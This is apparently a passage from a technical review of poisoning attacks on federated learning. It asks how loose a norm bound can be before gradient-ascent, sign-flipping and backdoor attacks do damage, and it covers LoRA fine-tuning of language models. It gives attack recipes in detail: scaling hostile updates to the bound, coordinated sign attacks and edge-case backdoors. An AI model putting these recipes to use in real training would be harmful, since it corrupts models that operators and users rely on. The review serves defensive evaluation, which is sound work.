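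$$\lVert\gamma u-h\rVert_2^2=\gamma^2-2\gamma\,(u\cdot h)+\lVert h\rVert_2^2 .$$

Gradient ascent should produce a hostile update that points against the honest average, which makes the dot product $u\cdot h$ negative. The expression then grows with $\gamma$, so the attacker should use the greatest permitted length, $B$. If $u\cdot h$ is positive, the expression is an upward-opening parabola in $\gamma$, and $\gamma=B$ still gives a larger value than any smaller $\gamma$ as long as $B>2\,(u\cdot h)$. An update longer than $B$ gains the attacker nothing, whether the server clips it or rejects it.

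The attacker therefore multiplies $x$ by $B/\lVert x\rVert_2$ and sends the result. This calculation uses no honest updates, so a single compromised client can run the attack with the global model, its own data and the value of $B$. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows $B$ and cite "Kirchoff's law", presumably meaning Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works.

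### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss over everyone's data is $L=\tfrac12 w_1^2+2w_2^2$. The loss is lowest at (0, 0) and rises more steeply along $w_2$ than along $w_1$. The model is currently at (4, 1), where the loss is 10. Three honest clients each take one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25. Their data differ a little, so they send the updates (−1.2, −0.8), (−0.8, −1.2) and (−1, −1). If no other clients take part and the server applies the full average, the model moves to (3, 0) and the loss falls to 4.5.

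A fourth client joins and runs PGA for three steps with the same learning rate. The gradient is $(w_1, 4w_2)$, so each ascent step multiplies $w_1$ by 1.25 and $w_2$ by 2. The client's copy moves from (4, 1) to (5, 2), (6.25, 4) and then (7.81, 8). Subtracting the starting point gives the update (3.81, 7), which has length 7.97.

Without a bound, the average of the four updates is (0.20, 1.00). The model moves to (4.20, 2.00) and the loss rises from 10 to 16.8, even though the attacker has not scaled its update.

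With $B$ = 1.5, the honest updates pass unchanged because their norms are all between 1.41 and 1.45. The attacker has to rescale the hostile update to (0.72, 1.32). The average becomes (−0.57, −0.42), the model moves to (3.43, 0.58), and the loss falls to 6.55. With a quarter of the clients, the attacker has slowed training considerably but has not reversed it.

### How earlier attacks chose a direction

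Earlier attacks computed their direction from the honest updates alone. Most were designed to evade defences that compare clients' updates, so they try to make a hostile update look ordinary.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that shifts every weight a small distance from its honest average. For each weight $j$, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values and sends $\mu_j+z\sigma_j$. The attacker chooses the largest $z$ that should still leave enough honest workers beyond the hostile value to form a majority together with the hostile workers. If 24 of 50 workers are hostile, a majority of 26 requires two such honest workers, and the normal distribution then gives $z$ = 1.75. In the paper's experiments, 20% of the workers were enough to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 50%.

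Papers disagree about how much the attacker must know. Baruch and colleagues present this attack as the first that needs only the corrupted workers' own data, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* describes it as assuming complete knowledge of the honest gradients. The attack needs only their mean and spread, which hostile workers can estimate from their own data if all workers have similar data, but in federated learning they usually don't. A lone compromised client also has only one honest update, so it cannot measure the spread unless it splits up its data.

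Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, try to push the global model as far as possible against the direction it would have moved without the attack. Their attack takes only the sign of each entry of the honest average, reverses it, and looks for a step size that the server's rule will accept. Against Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, they raised the error rate of a digit classifier from 11% to 75%. They tested attackers who know every client's data and attackers who know only the data on compromised clients, and they consider the first kind an upper bound with limited practical relevance.

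Shejwalkar and Houmansadr start from the honest average $h$ and add a multiple of a fixed direction $p$, giving $h+\gamma p$. For $p$, they try the negative of the average, the negative of its signs, and the negative of each weight's standard deviation. Their min-max attack then increases $\gamma$ until the hostile update's largest distance from any honest update equals the largest distance between two honest updates. Min-sum applies a similar limit to the sum of squared distances and usually ends up closer to the average. The attacker doesn't need to know the server's aggregation rule for either attack. Both work best when the attacker has all the honest updates, but the attacker can use updates computed on compromised clients instead.

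In the worked example, min-max with the reversed average produces the update (−0.65, −0.65), and *A Little Is Enough* produces the same vector with $z$ = 1.75 and a standard deviation of 0.2. This vector still points downhill, and if the fourth client sends it, the loss falls to 4.78, almost as far as with no attacker. Staying close to the honest clients is sensible if the server removes outliers, but a norm bound does not require it, and here it wastes most of the attacker's available influence.

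This can happen in real training too. *FedReview* (2024) reports that min-max and min-sum were ineffective on two datasets even when the server had no defence, and attributes this to the small scaling factor that the attacks allow in practical training. The hostile update is $-(\gamma/\lVert h\rVert_2-1)\,h$, where $h$ is the honest average, so it opposes the honest clients only if $\gamma$ exceeds the length of $h$. In the example it does not, because $\gamma$ is 0.49 and the length of $h$ is 1.41. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr saw much larger effects, including a loss of 79.5 points on handwritten characters with 20% hostile clients. Their clients sent the gradient of a single batch, whereas clients in ordinary federated learning train for many steps.

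### Why the current model should help

The damage depends heavily on the choice of direction. In one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests on photos, the standard-deviation direction lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, the reversed signs by 16.3 and the reversed average by 14.2. On digits with Krum, the reversed signs lowered accuracy by 24.1 points, while the reversed average raised it by 4.7. No single direction was best in every test, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggested that attackers try all three in a small simulation and use the most damaging one. They left the search for the best direction to future work.

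PGA replaces this fixed set of directions with one computed from the model itself. Shejwalkar and colleagues expected this to help because gradient ascent adapts the update to the dataset and the current weights as well as to the server's rule. If two models produce the same honest updates, the earlier attacks send the same malicious update to both, even if one model is much more fragile. Gradient ascent changes the weights in the direction that increases the loss and can find the weights to which the loss is most sensitive.

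The advantage should be greatest late in training. When the model has nearly converged, the honest updates largely cancel and their average carries little information about where the model is vulnerable, but the loss can still rise steeply in some directions. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that PGA outperformed the earlier attacks in their experiments. Against plain averaging, however, all model-poisoning attacks amount to sending an arbitrarily large malicious update.

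### What PGA does not maximise

The stated objective is a distance between two averages. Under an L2 bound, one can find its exact maximum without any gradient ascent. The vector of length $B$ that lies furthest from $h$ points directly away from it, so the solution is

$$x=-B\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert_2}.$$

The update that maximizes the distance objective is the honest average with its direction reversed and its length set to $B$. An ascent update generally points in a different direction, so it falls short of the maximum. PGA is best understood as a compromise in which gradient ascent on the loss sets the direction and the distance objective sets only the length.

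Maximising the distance would not guarantee the greatest harm either. The table compares four updates in the worked example, all within the bound of 1.5. The last, found by solving for it directly, raises the loss after averaging as much as the bound allows.

| Hostile update | Distance between the averages | Loss after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max: (−0.65, −0.65) | 0.122 | 4.78 |
| PGA: (0.72, 1.32) | 0.721 | 6.55 |
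| Honest average reversed: (1.06, 1.06) | 0.729 | 6.71 |
| Most harmful: (1.37, 0.62) | 0.717 | 6.78 |

PGA ranks third in damage, although it moves the average further than the most harmful update does. Its three ascent steps moved the update mainly along the steep weight $w_2$, and the honest clients correct almost all of that change in the same round. They are slow to correct damage along $w_1$. PGA doesn't account for these corrections because it computes the ascent as if no other clients were training.

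The order can change during training. If the model is at (1, 0.1), with the same learning rate and bound, PGA leaves the loss at 0.743 and the reversed average leaves it at 0.728. Both are above the starting loss of 0.52, so here one attacker in four does reverse the round's progress. The toy loss shows that PGA need not be the worst update a bound permits, but not which attack does more damage on a real network. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not prove that PGA is the worst, and in their comparison of defences they list the theoretical robustness of norm bounding as "not established".

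An attacker could mount a stronger attack within a single round by estimating $h$ from the compromised clients' data and running gradient ascent on the loss of the model after averaging, returning to the permitted region at every step. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr fixed the direction in advance because most robust rules are not differentiable, which makes the full problem hard to solve with gradients. Clipping followed by averaging is much simpler. In the worked example, gradient ascent would give the last row of the table.

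Loss is also only a proxy for accuracy. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, but each wrong answer counts as one error regardless of confidence. Gradient ascent can therefore use part of the norm-bounded update to make existing mistakes worse. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy would do better to target examples that the model only just gets right.

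Finally, PGA is greedy. Each round, it starts from the model the server sends and does not plan for later rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, argue that attacks coordinated only within single rounds partly cancel themselves out over time. So even if PGA, a strong attack, does little damage at a given bound and attacker share, a determined attacker may do more under the same bound.

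### Fitting the attack to an L-infinity bound

Shejwalkar and colleagues designed PGA's rescaling for the L2 norm. Under an L-infinity bound $b$, the attacker can either rescale the update or project it. Rescaling divides every entry by the same number so that the largest equals $b$, which preserves the update's direction. Projection in the strict sense clamps each entry separately, as a clipping server does. With $b$ = 1, the ascent update (3.81, 7) becomes (0.54, 1) if rescaled and (1, 1) if clamped.

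The difference can be very large in a model with many parameters. Suppose one entry of an update is 50 times as large as all the others. On the digit model with a bound of 0.01, rescaling would leave nearly every entry at 0.0002 and the L2 norm at about 0.04. If the attacker instead multiplied the update by a large number and then clamped it, every non-zero entry would reach the cap and the L2 norm would be about 2.1. The distance objective also has a different solution under this bound. Every entry should be at the cap, with the opposite sign to the corresponding entry of $h$, which is the direction Fang and colleagues use.

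Lycklama and colleagues tested PGA under L-infinity bounds but do not say how they fitted the update to the bound in those tests. For their targeted attack, they describe projecting the update after every training step and then multiplying it by a scaling factor, the bound divided by the update's norm. With the L-infinity norm, this multiplication rescales the whole update according to its largest entry. If they also rescaled PGA's update this way, their L-infinity tests probably used a much weaker attack than the bound allows, and the damage they measured would understate the risk. Their L2 tests do not have this ambiguity, because shortening a vector to length $B$ is the same as projecting it onto a ball of radius $B$.

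## At what bound the damage becomes noticeable

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured how the damage from PGA grows with the number of compromised clients. Lycklama and colleagues varied the norm bound in an appendix to *RoFL* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2023). Their results are the best-known figures for how loose a bound can be before an untargeted attack does visible harm.

### The experiment

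Lycklama and colleagues ran PGA for 500 rounds on their two pre-trained image classifiers. The first is LeNet5, a small convolutional network that starts at 88% accuracy on the handwritten digits of Federated-MNIST. Each of the 3,383 clients holds about 100 images from one writer, and the server selects 30 clients per round. The second is ResNet-20, a deeper network with about six times as many weights, which starts at 80% accuracy on the photos of CIFAR-10. The 50,000 photos, in ten classes, are divided unevenly among 100 clients, and the server selects 40 clients per round.

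The study tested a fixed L2 bound, a median-based L2 bound with multiplier $r$, and a fixed L-infinity bound. For each, it recorded the values at which the impact stayed below 6 points, which it defined as "negligible".

The paper does not give the attacker's share of each round, α, for this experiment. It says only that the set-up matches its backdoor tests, in which the basic sustained attack has one hostile client in every round, so α would be 3.3% on digits and 2.5% on photos. In some other backdoor tests, hostile clients made up as much as half of each round, but the paper presents those as a separate experiment. The untargeted thresholds therefore almost certainly apply to one hostile client per round. On photos, the server picks 40 of the 100 clients each round, so an attacker who controls two or three of them gets about one into each round.

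### The thresholds and the margin

The table compares the thresholds for untargeted damage with the bounds a server might choose. These bounds come from the backdoor tests, where they stopped backdoors aimed at common inputs and did little or no harm to the main task.

| Task | Kind of bound | Untargeted impact under 6 points | Bound a server might choose | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fixed L2 | below 10 | 1 | 10 times |
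| Digits | Median multiplier $r$ | below 15 | 1.5 | 10 times |
| Digits | L-infinity | below 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 times |
| Photos | Fixed L2 | below 20 | 5 | 4 times |
| Photos | Median multiplier $r$ | below 15 | 1.5 | 10 times |
| Photos | L-infinity | below 0.05 | 0.05 | none |

The fixed and median-based L2 thresholds agree fairly well. If the clients' median norms stay in the range seen at $r$ = 1.5, the median-based threshold of $r$ = 15 corresponds to a bound of 2.4 to 8.6 on digits, where the fixed threshold is 10, and 20 to 28 on photos, where the fixed threshold is 20.

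On photos, one client in 40 with an update of length 20 adds a vector of length 0.5 to the average, and the server applies only 40% of the average, so the attacker moves the model by 0.2. On digits, one client in 30 with an update of length 10 moves the model by 0.33. The higher fixed threshold on photos therefore does not mean that the photo model is harder to damage.

The steps between the tested bounds seem to have been coarse. Lycklama and colleagues describe the impact as negligible below $r$ = 15 and the attack as starting to work from $r$ = 30, but they do not say where in between the damage begins. For a server with $r$ = 1.5, the margin is therefore somewhere between 10 and 20 times. (Backdoors already succeed at $r$ = 15.)

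The last row of the table is less reassuring. On photos, an L-infinity bound of 0.05 stopped the backdoor, but untargeted damage was negligible only below 0.05. Lycklama and colleagues may have meant to include 0.05 itself, but even then there is no margin between the two bounds. They conclude that untargeted attacks need a much larger bound than targeted ones, citing the median multiplier as an example, but their results for L-infinity bounds on photos do not support this.

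*SLVR* (2025), a defence that tests each client's update on other clients' data, also includes a bound at 1.5 times the median norm. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) sets the bound at the median and shortens any update above it to the smallest norm in the round. By RoFL's thresholds, a bound at the median leaves a margin of at least 15 times, but shortening updates to the smallest norm looks risky. A hostile client could send an update close to zero, and the server would then shrink every update above the median to almost nothing if it applied only this rule.

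### Why the damage starts near these values

The condition for reversing a round's progress gives a rough idea of why one attacker per round needs a multiplier of 15 or more. In units of the round's median norm, the hostile update has length $r$. If the honest average has length $c$ and the attacker pushes directly against it, the condition is

$$\alpha r>(1-\alpha)\,c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,c .$$

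That is $r>29c$ with one attacker among 30 clients and $r>39c$ with one among 40.

$c$ depends on how closely the honest clients' updates agree. If they all send the same update, $c$ is 1. If their updates are unrelated, they are roughly at right angles to one another, and the average of 29 such vectors has a length of $1/\sqrt{29}$, or 0.19. Depending on the agreement, the attacker needs a multiplier between 5.4 and 29 on digits and between 6.2 and 39 on photos. Lycklama and colleagues saw the damage begin between 15 and 30, which fits both ranges.

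At $r$ = 1.5, the attacker contributes only 0.05 on digits, while honest clients with nothing in common still contribute 0.18. One attacker per round therefore cannot reverse a typical round at the bound a server would choose. Slower damage is still possible, because small pushes in the same direction could add up over hundreds of rounds while the honest clients' disagreements average out.

The thresholds assume one attacker. With three attackers among 30 clients, the formula's condition falls from $r>29c$ to $r>9c$, so a server that expects several attackers per round cannot rely on a tenfold margin.

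### Is a loss of six points negligible?

Lycklama and colleagues do not explain why they chose 6 points as the threshold. Few operators would ignore a loss that large. If the digit model's accuracy falls from 88% to 82%, it makes 50% more errors. If the photo model's falls from 80% to 74%, it makes 30% more. The relative increase is larger when the clean model is more accurate, and a fall from 95% to 89% more than doubles the errors.

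Starting from pre-trained models makes the 6-point cutoff even more lenient. Suppose clean training would raise the digit model's accuracy from 88% to 93%, but an attack stops all learning, so the model stays at 88%. The impact is 5 points, which is negligible by this definition, even though the operator has gained nothing from 500 rounds of training. Lycklama and colleagues chose models that had not fully converged to see effects on convergence, but this cutoff can hide such effects.

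An operator who accepts a loss of only 1 point would need a tighter bound than the table suggests, and the margin probably leaves room for one. The most that one client can shift the average is proportional to the bound, so lowering $r$ from 15 to 1.5 cuts this shift to a tenth. If the damage shrank in proportion, a loss of 6 points would become 0.6. It might well shrink faster, because honest clients can correct a small shift more easily than a large one. But this is an extrapolation, and it assumes that PGA is close to the worst attack.

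### What the thresholds show about the two norms

The L-infinity thresholds allow an L2 norm of up to $b\sqrt d$, which is about 21 on digits and 26 on photos, compared with L2 thresholds of 10 and 20. At first sight, the models tolerated larger hostile updates under the L-infinity bound than under the L2 bound.

This may be because an update does less harm when it is spread evenly over all the weights. To reach an L2 norm of 21 on digits, the attacker has to change every weight by exactly 0.1, including the many that hardly affect the output. An L2 bound of 10 lets the attacker put the whole change into the weights that affect the output most.

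But Lycklama and colleagues may have rescaled PGA's updates instead of clamping them, in which case the hostile updates may never have come near a norm of 21. The L-infinity thresholds would then be partly due to a weak attack, so the figures do not show that an L-infinity bound protects better.

Comparing the norms at equal L2 length is also unfair, because what matters in practice is how much each bound hinders honest clients. A better test would set both bounds as tight as honest training allows and then run the strongest attack against each. The table shows equal margins for the two norms on digits, but on photos the fixed L2 bound has a margin of four and the L-infinity bound has none. This is only slight evidence for L2, because it comes from one task and the bounds were varied in coarse steps.

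Reusing an L-infinity threshold on a larger model is also unsafe, because the same threshold allows a larger L2 norm. A bound of 0.05 allows an L2 norm of 26 on the photo model and about 1,600 on a model with a billion weights. Honest updates may also grow with model size, but not necessarily at the same rate.

### A stronger attack against an ordinary bound

*SLVR* contains the most worrying later result for median-based bounds. It mainly tests a new defence, but for comparison it includes a norm bound under which the server rejects any update longer than a multiple of the previous round's median length. Ten of the 100 clients are hostile, and each result is the average of ten runs. The table gives the accuracy after 500 rounds with the norm bound in place. The simple attacks are random noise, label flipping and sign flipping.

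| Dataset in *SLVR* | Accuracy under simple attacks | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 97.0–98.3% | 88.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 86.7–87.3% | 70.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.5–93.2% | 19.8% |
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 77.8–79.1% | 21.8% |

Accuracy on photos fell by about 57 points, to not far above the 10% expected from guessing. With the new defence, which keeps only the updates that do best on other clients' data, accuracy stayed above 73%.

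The adaptive attack takes the reversed signs that Fang and colleagues use and fits them to a norm bound. If $s$ holds the signs (+1 or −1) of the honest changes to each weight, its length is $\sqrt d$, so the longest permitted update against it is

$$x=-\frac{B}{\sqrt d}\,s ,$$

shortened by a tiny amount so that it passes the check. The attacker knows the bound because the server broadcasts it, and estimates $s$ from the compromised clients' own honest updates.

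Sign flipping also sends updates against the honest direction, but it caused almost no damage, probably because the malicious clients don't coordinate. Each one reverses an update computed on its own data, so the ten malicious updates differ and partly cancel in the average. In the adaptive attack, all ten clients send the same vector, so their updates don't cancel. That vector also has the largest norm the bound allows, while a flipped update has only the norm of an ordinary one.

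This attack changes every weight by the same amount, so it is evidence against the idea that evenly spread updates are fairly harmless. The photo model in these tests has 11.2 million weights, so even an L2 bound of 20 would let the attack move each weight by only 0.006. An L-infinity bound of 0.05 would not limit that update.

The result is hard to reconcile with RoFL's thresholds if one looks only at the attackers' total contribution. If the server set the bound in this comparison at 1.5 times the median norm, as *SLVR* does in its own protocol, ten attackers in 100 would contribute 0.15 median norms to each average. In RoFL's photo task, one attacker in 40 at $r$ just under 15 contributes almost 0.375 and does negligible damage. A contribution less than half as large would therefore have wrecked the model in *SLVR*'s comparison. The two contributions would match if the multiplier there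 were about 3.75.

Several differences might account for this. The network is about 40 times as large, the researchers divided the data more unevenly among the clients, and the attack differs from PGA. The number of honest clients also matters. If the updates of 90 honest clients point in unrelated directions, they contribute only about 0.095 median norms to the average, less than the attackers' 0.15. Ten coordinated attackers can then reverse a round even at $r$ = 1.5. The rough calculation above is therefore consistent with both results, but the tenfold margin no longer holds.

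*SLVR* shows that "negligible below $r$ = 15" is not a general rule for untargeted attacks, but it does not replace RoFL's thresholds because it does not trace the damage over a range of bounds. RoFL tested only PGA, and *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* points out that other harmful updates can have plausible entries, distances or directions. Zhang and colleagues built a common benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences because most papers test defences in isolation and with inconsistent settings. Until someone runs several attacks over the same range of bounds, a threshold from one paper is weak evidence about the attack in another.

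### Language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated RoFL's sweep of bounds for either image or language models. Most other work fixes the bound and varies the attack or the number of attackers. One exception is work that tests different clipping bounds against MPAF, an attack that pushes the model in the same direction every round.

The closest evidence for language models comes from Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*. They trained small models from scratch with 200 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked 20 clients at random. Hostile clients kept their input text but replaced every word or word fragment the model had to predict with a random one, then trained as usual. This is data poisoning, so in principle it is weaker than PGA, but Li and colleagues let the attacker control up to 40% of clients.

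Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely continuations. For a GPT-style model trained on Wikipedia text divided evenly among clients, raising the share of hostile clients from zero to 40% increased perplexity by 28% under plain averaging and by 48% under norm-bounded averaging.

The bound did not help, and may have made things worse. A plausible explanation is that clients who train normally on corrupted text send updates of ordinary length, so clipping shortens honest updates about as much as malicious ones. However, each percentage is relative to the same method's result without an attack, so a steeper rise does not necessarily mean a worse final model. Li and colleagues also scored each run at its best checkpoint, which could hide a collapse late in training.

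The models were poor. Even with the best defence, perplexity under attack was about 1,280, whereas a well-trained language model scores in the tens on such text. The experiment's conditions were also far from RoFL's, with eight hostile clients in an average round instead of one. The results are a reason not to assume that a norm bound stops untargeted damage in language models, but they do not show at what bound the damage becomes noticeable.

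Organisations that adapt a large language model usually fine-tune one that somebody else has already trained. Federated versions often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices, $P$ and $Q$, whose product $PQ$ the server adds to them. Clients then have far fewer numbers to send. But a bound on those numbers no longer limits the change to the model directly. If a client changes the matrices by $p$ and $q$, the product changes by

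$$(P+p)(Q+q)-PQ=pQ+Pq+pq .$$

If the server limits the L2 norms of $p$ and $q$, the updates to $P$ and $Q$, to $b$, the product can change by as much as $b\lVert P\rVert_2+b\lVert Q\rVert_2+b^2$, where each norm is taken over all the entries of a matrix. With $b$ = 0.1, this limit is 0.21 when $P$ and $Q$ have norm 1 and 1.01 when they have norm 5, so the same bound allows nearly five times as much change with the larger matrices. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits the separate submission of the two matrices by making each look normal while their product is harmful.

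Other recent work on federated fine-tuning assumes bounded attackers without establishing which bound is safe. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), the attackers keep their LoRA weights within a set distance of the global model's to avoid detection. *Thermo-FL* (2026) resets a norm limit every round and rejects updates that exceed it, but it also rejects updates that point away from the model's recent progress and clips individual entries in the rest. A server that uses LoRA and relies on a norm bound would at least have to measure the norm of the product of the LoRA matrices and calibrate the bound on its own clients' updates.

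## Why targeted attacks succeed under tighter bounds

A norm bound that makes PGA nearly harmless can still let a backdoor through. The bound needed to stop one depends mainly on which inputs the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Lycklama and colleagues distinguish common targets, which many honest clients have in their data, from rare targets, which almost none have. In their tests, a moderate bound stopped backdoors on common targets, but an attacker who took part in many rounds could still plant one on a rare target.

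### Backdoors on common inputs

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, one of the 30 clients in each round tried to make a digit classifier read certain writers' 7s as 1s. This client trained on mislabeled images while keeping its update within a thirtieth of the norm bound, then multiplied the update by 30 to use the whole bound. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor, but bounds of 5 and 10 did not. Most honest updates had norms below 2, so even a bound only a few times the norm of an ordinary update was too loose. Adding a little random noise to every weight weakened the backdoor at a bound of 5, with little harm to the main task.

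Lycklama and colleagues used the same kind of digit backdoor, with 310 images of 7s from 30 writers. On photos, they tried to make the model label green cars as birds. With no bound and one hostile client in every round, the backdoor worked on more than 95% of the digit images and more than 80% of the photos. An L2 bound of 1.0 on digits or 5.0 on photos prevented this, as did a median-based bound with $r$ = 1.5. Fixed bounds of 10 on digits and 30 on photos were too loose to prevent it. With median-based bounds, the backdoors had significant success when $r$ was 15 or higher.

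Three attacks that adapt to the bound all failed at $r$ = 1.5 and worked at $r$ = 15. The first uses projection and scaling, as Sun and colleagues did. Neurotoxin puts the backdoor into weights that honest clients seldom change. Anticipate simulates the next few rounds of honest training and looks for an update whose effect will survive them. At $r$ = 15, projection did best on digits and Neurotoxin did best on photos.

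Norm bounds work best against an attacker who takes part in only one round, because such an attack depends on a greatly enlarged update. Bounds of 4 on digits and 5 on photos stopped all three attacks in this setting. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, that clipping cut the success of a scaled one-round attack from 99.4% to zero on photos and from 87.6% to 0.5% on handwritten characters.

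An attacker with more clients can make up for a tight bound. At $r$ = 1.5, the digit backdoor of Lycklama and colleagues had almost no success with two hostile clients among 30, but more than 50% with eight. Eight updates of 1.5 median norms add up to 12 median norms, against 22 honest clients. That is the same ratio as one update of about 16 median norms against 29 honest clients, and a single attacker did succeed at $r$ = 15. This suggests that the attackers' total push relative to the honest clients' matters more than the length of any one update. On photos, success passed 50% when half the clients in each round were hostile.

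### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing unusual targets, which produces what they call an edge-case backdoor. The attacker picks a set of inputs that each have a probability of at most $p$ under the distribution of ordinary data, for some small $p > 0$, and assigns them any labels. They exclude $p = 0$ because inputs that could never occur in ordinary data are easier to detect.

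These attacks target inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely appear in the training or test data. Examples include Southwest Airlines planes labeled as trucks, 7s in an unfamiliar handwriting style labeled as 1s, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labeled as negative.

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker mixes rare, mislabeled examples with ordinary ones and lets the client train as usual, which requires no control over the client's software. An attacker who does control the software can also project the weights back within the norm bound during training and scale the final update up to the bound. Wang and colleagues report that the backdoors survive norm clipping and work if 0.5% to 1% of all clients are hostile.

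Lycklama and colleagues then tested rare targets under the median-based bound they recommend, $r$ = 1.5, with one hostile client in every round. The digit target was European-style 7s with a horizontal bar, and the photo target was Southwest Airlines planes. The backdoor reached 50% success after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on photos, while backdoors on common targets stayed below 10% throughout. Images of random noise were easier still, and the models memorized their false labels almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds.

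Under the bound, an attacker who took part in only one round could not plant even a rare backdoor, but one who took part in every round hardly needed to manipulate updates. Training normally on mislabeled rare images was at least about half as successful as the full attack. On random noise, it was about as successful as the full attack.

### Triggers

Attackers can also create rare inputs by adding a pattern called a trigger, such as a small white square, to ordinary images. The backdoored model then gives images with the trigger the attacker's chosen label. Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to their common targets and kept the bound, the number of attackers and the underlying images the same. The backdoor's success at $r$ = 1.5 rose by more than 85 points on digits and 25 points on photos.

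This may resolve an apparent contradiction with a later result. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that one adaptive client among 20 could defeat norm bounding at "any functional threshold", meaning any bound that leaves the model useful. On photos, the backdoor worked 90.5% of the time and the model was 87.9% accurate. Their attacker trains a backdoored model and rescales its update so that the norm equals the bound. This attack requires knowing only the bound, whereas their attacks on other defences assume the attacker sees every honest update before sending its own.

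If Fenaux and colleagues' backdoor used a trigger, as it probably did, their result agrees with the trigger test above. Their attacker also controlled 5% of the clients, twice the share in Lycklama and colleagues' photo tests. But Fenaux and colleagues do not list the bounds they tried, so we can't tell from their result whether a bound near the median norm would have failed against a common target.

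Dao and colleagues tested clipping against several kinds of backdoor. The attacker controlled 10% of all clients, and the server selected clients at random. The table shows each backdoor's average success rate over the last 30 of 300 attacked rounds.

| Backdoor in *BackFed* | Photos, no bound | Photos, clipped | Characters, no bound | Characters, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
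| Pattern split among attackers | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| Optimized pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Pattern from a trained generator (IBA) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Clipping made a large difference only to the split pattern on photos, and none to rare inputs. The hostile clients poisoned 20 of the 64 images in each batch and otherwise trained much like honest ones, so clipping probably shortened their updates no more than anyone else's. The paper gives its clipping threshold only in its published code, so its results are hard to put on the same scale as the others. The IBA row also makes the poisoning look more effective than it was, because optimized patterns of this kind fooled the photo model up to 60% of the time before any client had sent a poisoned update, which a limit on updates cannot prevent.

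### The two thresholds side by side

The next table compares the bounds from Lycklama and colleagues' backdoor tests with their thresholds for untargeted damage. It covers only common targets because attacks on rare ones succeed at $r$ = 1.5.

| Task and kind of bound | Stops common backdoors | Too loose for common backdoors | Untargeted impact under 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fixed L2 | 1 | 10 | below 10 |
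| Digits, median multiplier $r$ | 1.5 | 15 | below 15 |
| Digits, L-infinity | 0.01 | no figure | below 0.1 |
| Photos, fixed L2 | 5 | 30 | below 20 |
| Photos, median multiplier $r$ | 1.5 | 15 | below 15 |
| Photos, L-infinity | 0.05 | no figure | below 0.05 |

The gap is clearest for median-based bounds. Backdoors on common targets had significant success from $r$ = 15, whereas PGA became effective from $r$ = 30, the next value tested. The true gap could be larger than this factor of two, since the backdoors may start to work anywhere between 1.5 and 15. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest the lower part of that range, because their backdoor worked at a few times the usual norm of honest updates.

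For fixed bounds on photos, it is unclear which attack succeeds under the tighter bound. The backdoor starts to work at a bound somewhere between 5 and 30, and the untargeted attack at 20 or above, so the ranges overlap. For L-infinity bounds on photos, the figure is 0.05 for both attacks, so there is no visible gap, and the untargeted attack may even be harder to stop.

The evidence is much clearer for rare targets. One attacker per round could succeed with a targeted attack on them at $r$ = 1.5, while PGA with the same number of attackers did little harm at nearly ten times that bound.

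The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues provides a rough independent check. Norm clipping raised average accuracy under their untargeted model-poisoning attacks from 62.4% to 77.9% on digits and from 57.2% to 65.4% on photos. It lowered the average success of their data-poisoning and backdoor attacks on digits only from 76.7% to 75.6%. Clipping helped mainly against untargeted attacks, as Lycklama and colleagues would predict. However, the two groups of attacks are not comparable in strength. The untargeted group includes random noise and reversed updates, which can be very long and lose most of their effect when clipped. Even with clipping, digit accuracy under the untargeted attacks was far below the 95.1% that the benchmark's defences averaged without an attack.

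### Who pushes back

The usual explanation for the gap is that an untargeted attacker has to work against all the honest clients at once. If an attack makes a digit classifier worse at reading all digits, every honest client's loss rises, because they all have digits in their data. Their next round of training then moves the weights back towards better accuracy.

Honest clients counteract a backdoor on the 7s of 30 writers less than they counteract untargeted poisoning. Clients with similar 7s will correct the backdoor, but a client whose 7s look quite different may see no change in its loss. Sun and colleagues found that the attack became harder as they raised the number of target writers from 10 to 50. They give two reasons: more honest clients hold correctly labeled examples that counteract the attack, and the model has to fit more exceptions without getting worse at its main task. The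 experiment does not show how much each contributes.

When a backdoor targets rare inputs, few honest clients have data that would correct it. If no honest client has a photo of a Southwest plane, labeling such planes as trucks adds nothing to any honest client's loss. Honest training may still erase the backdoor while changing the same weights for other reasons, but this can take a long time.

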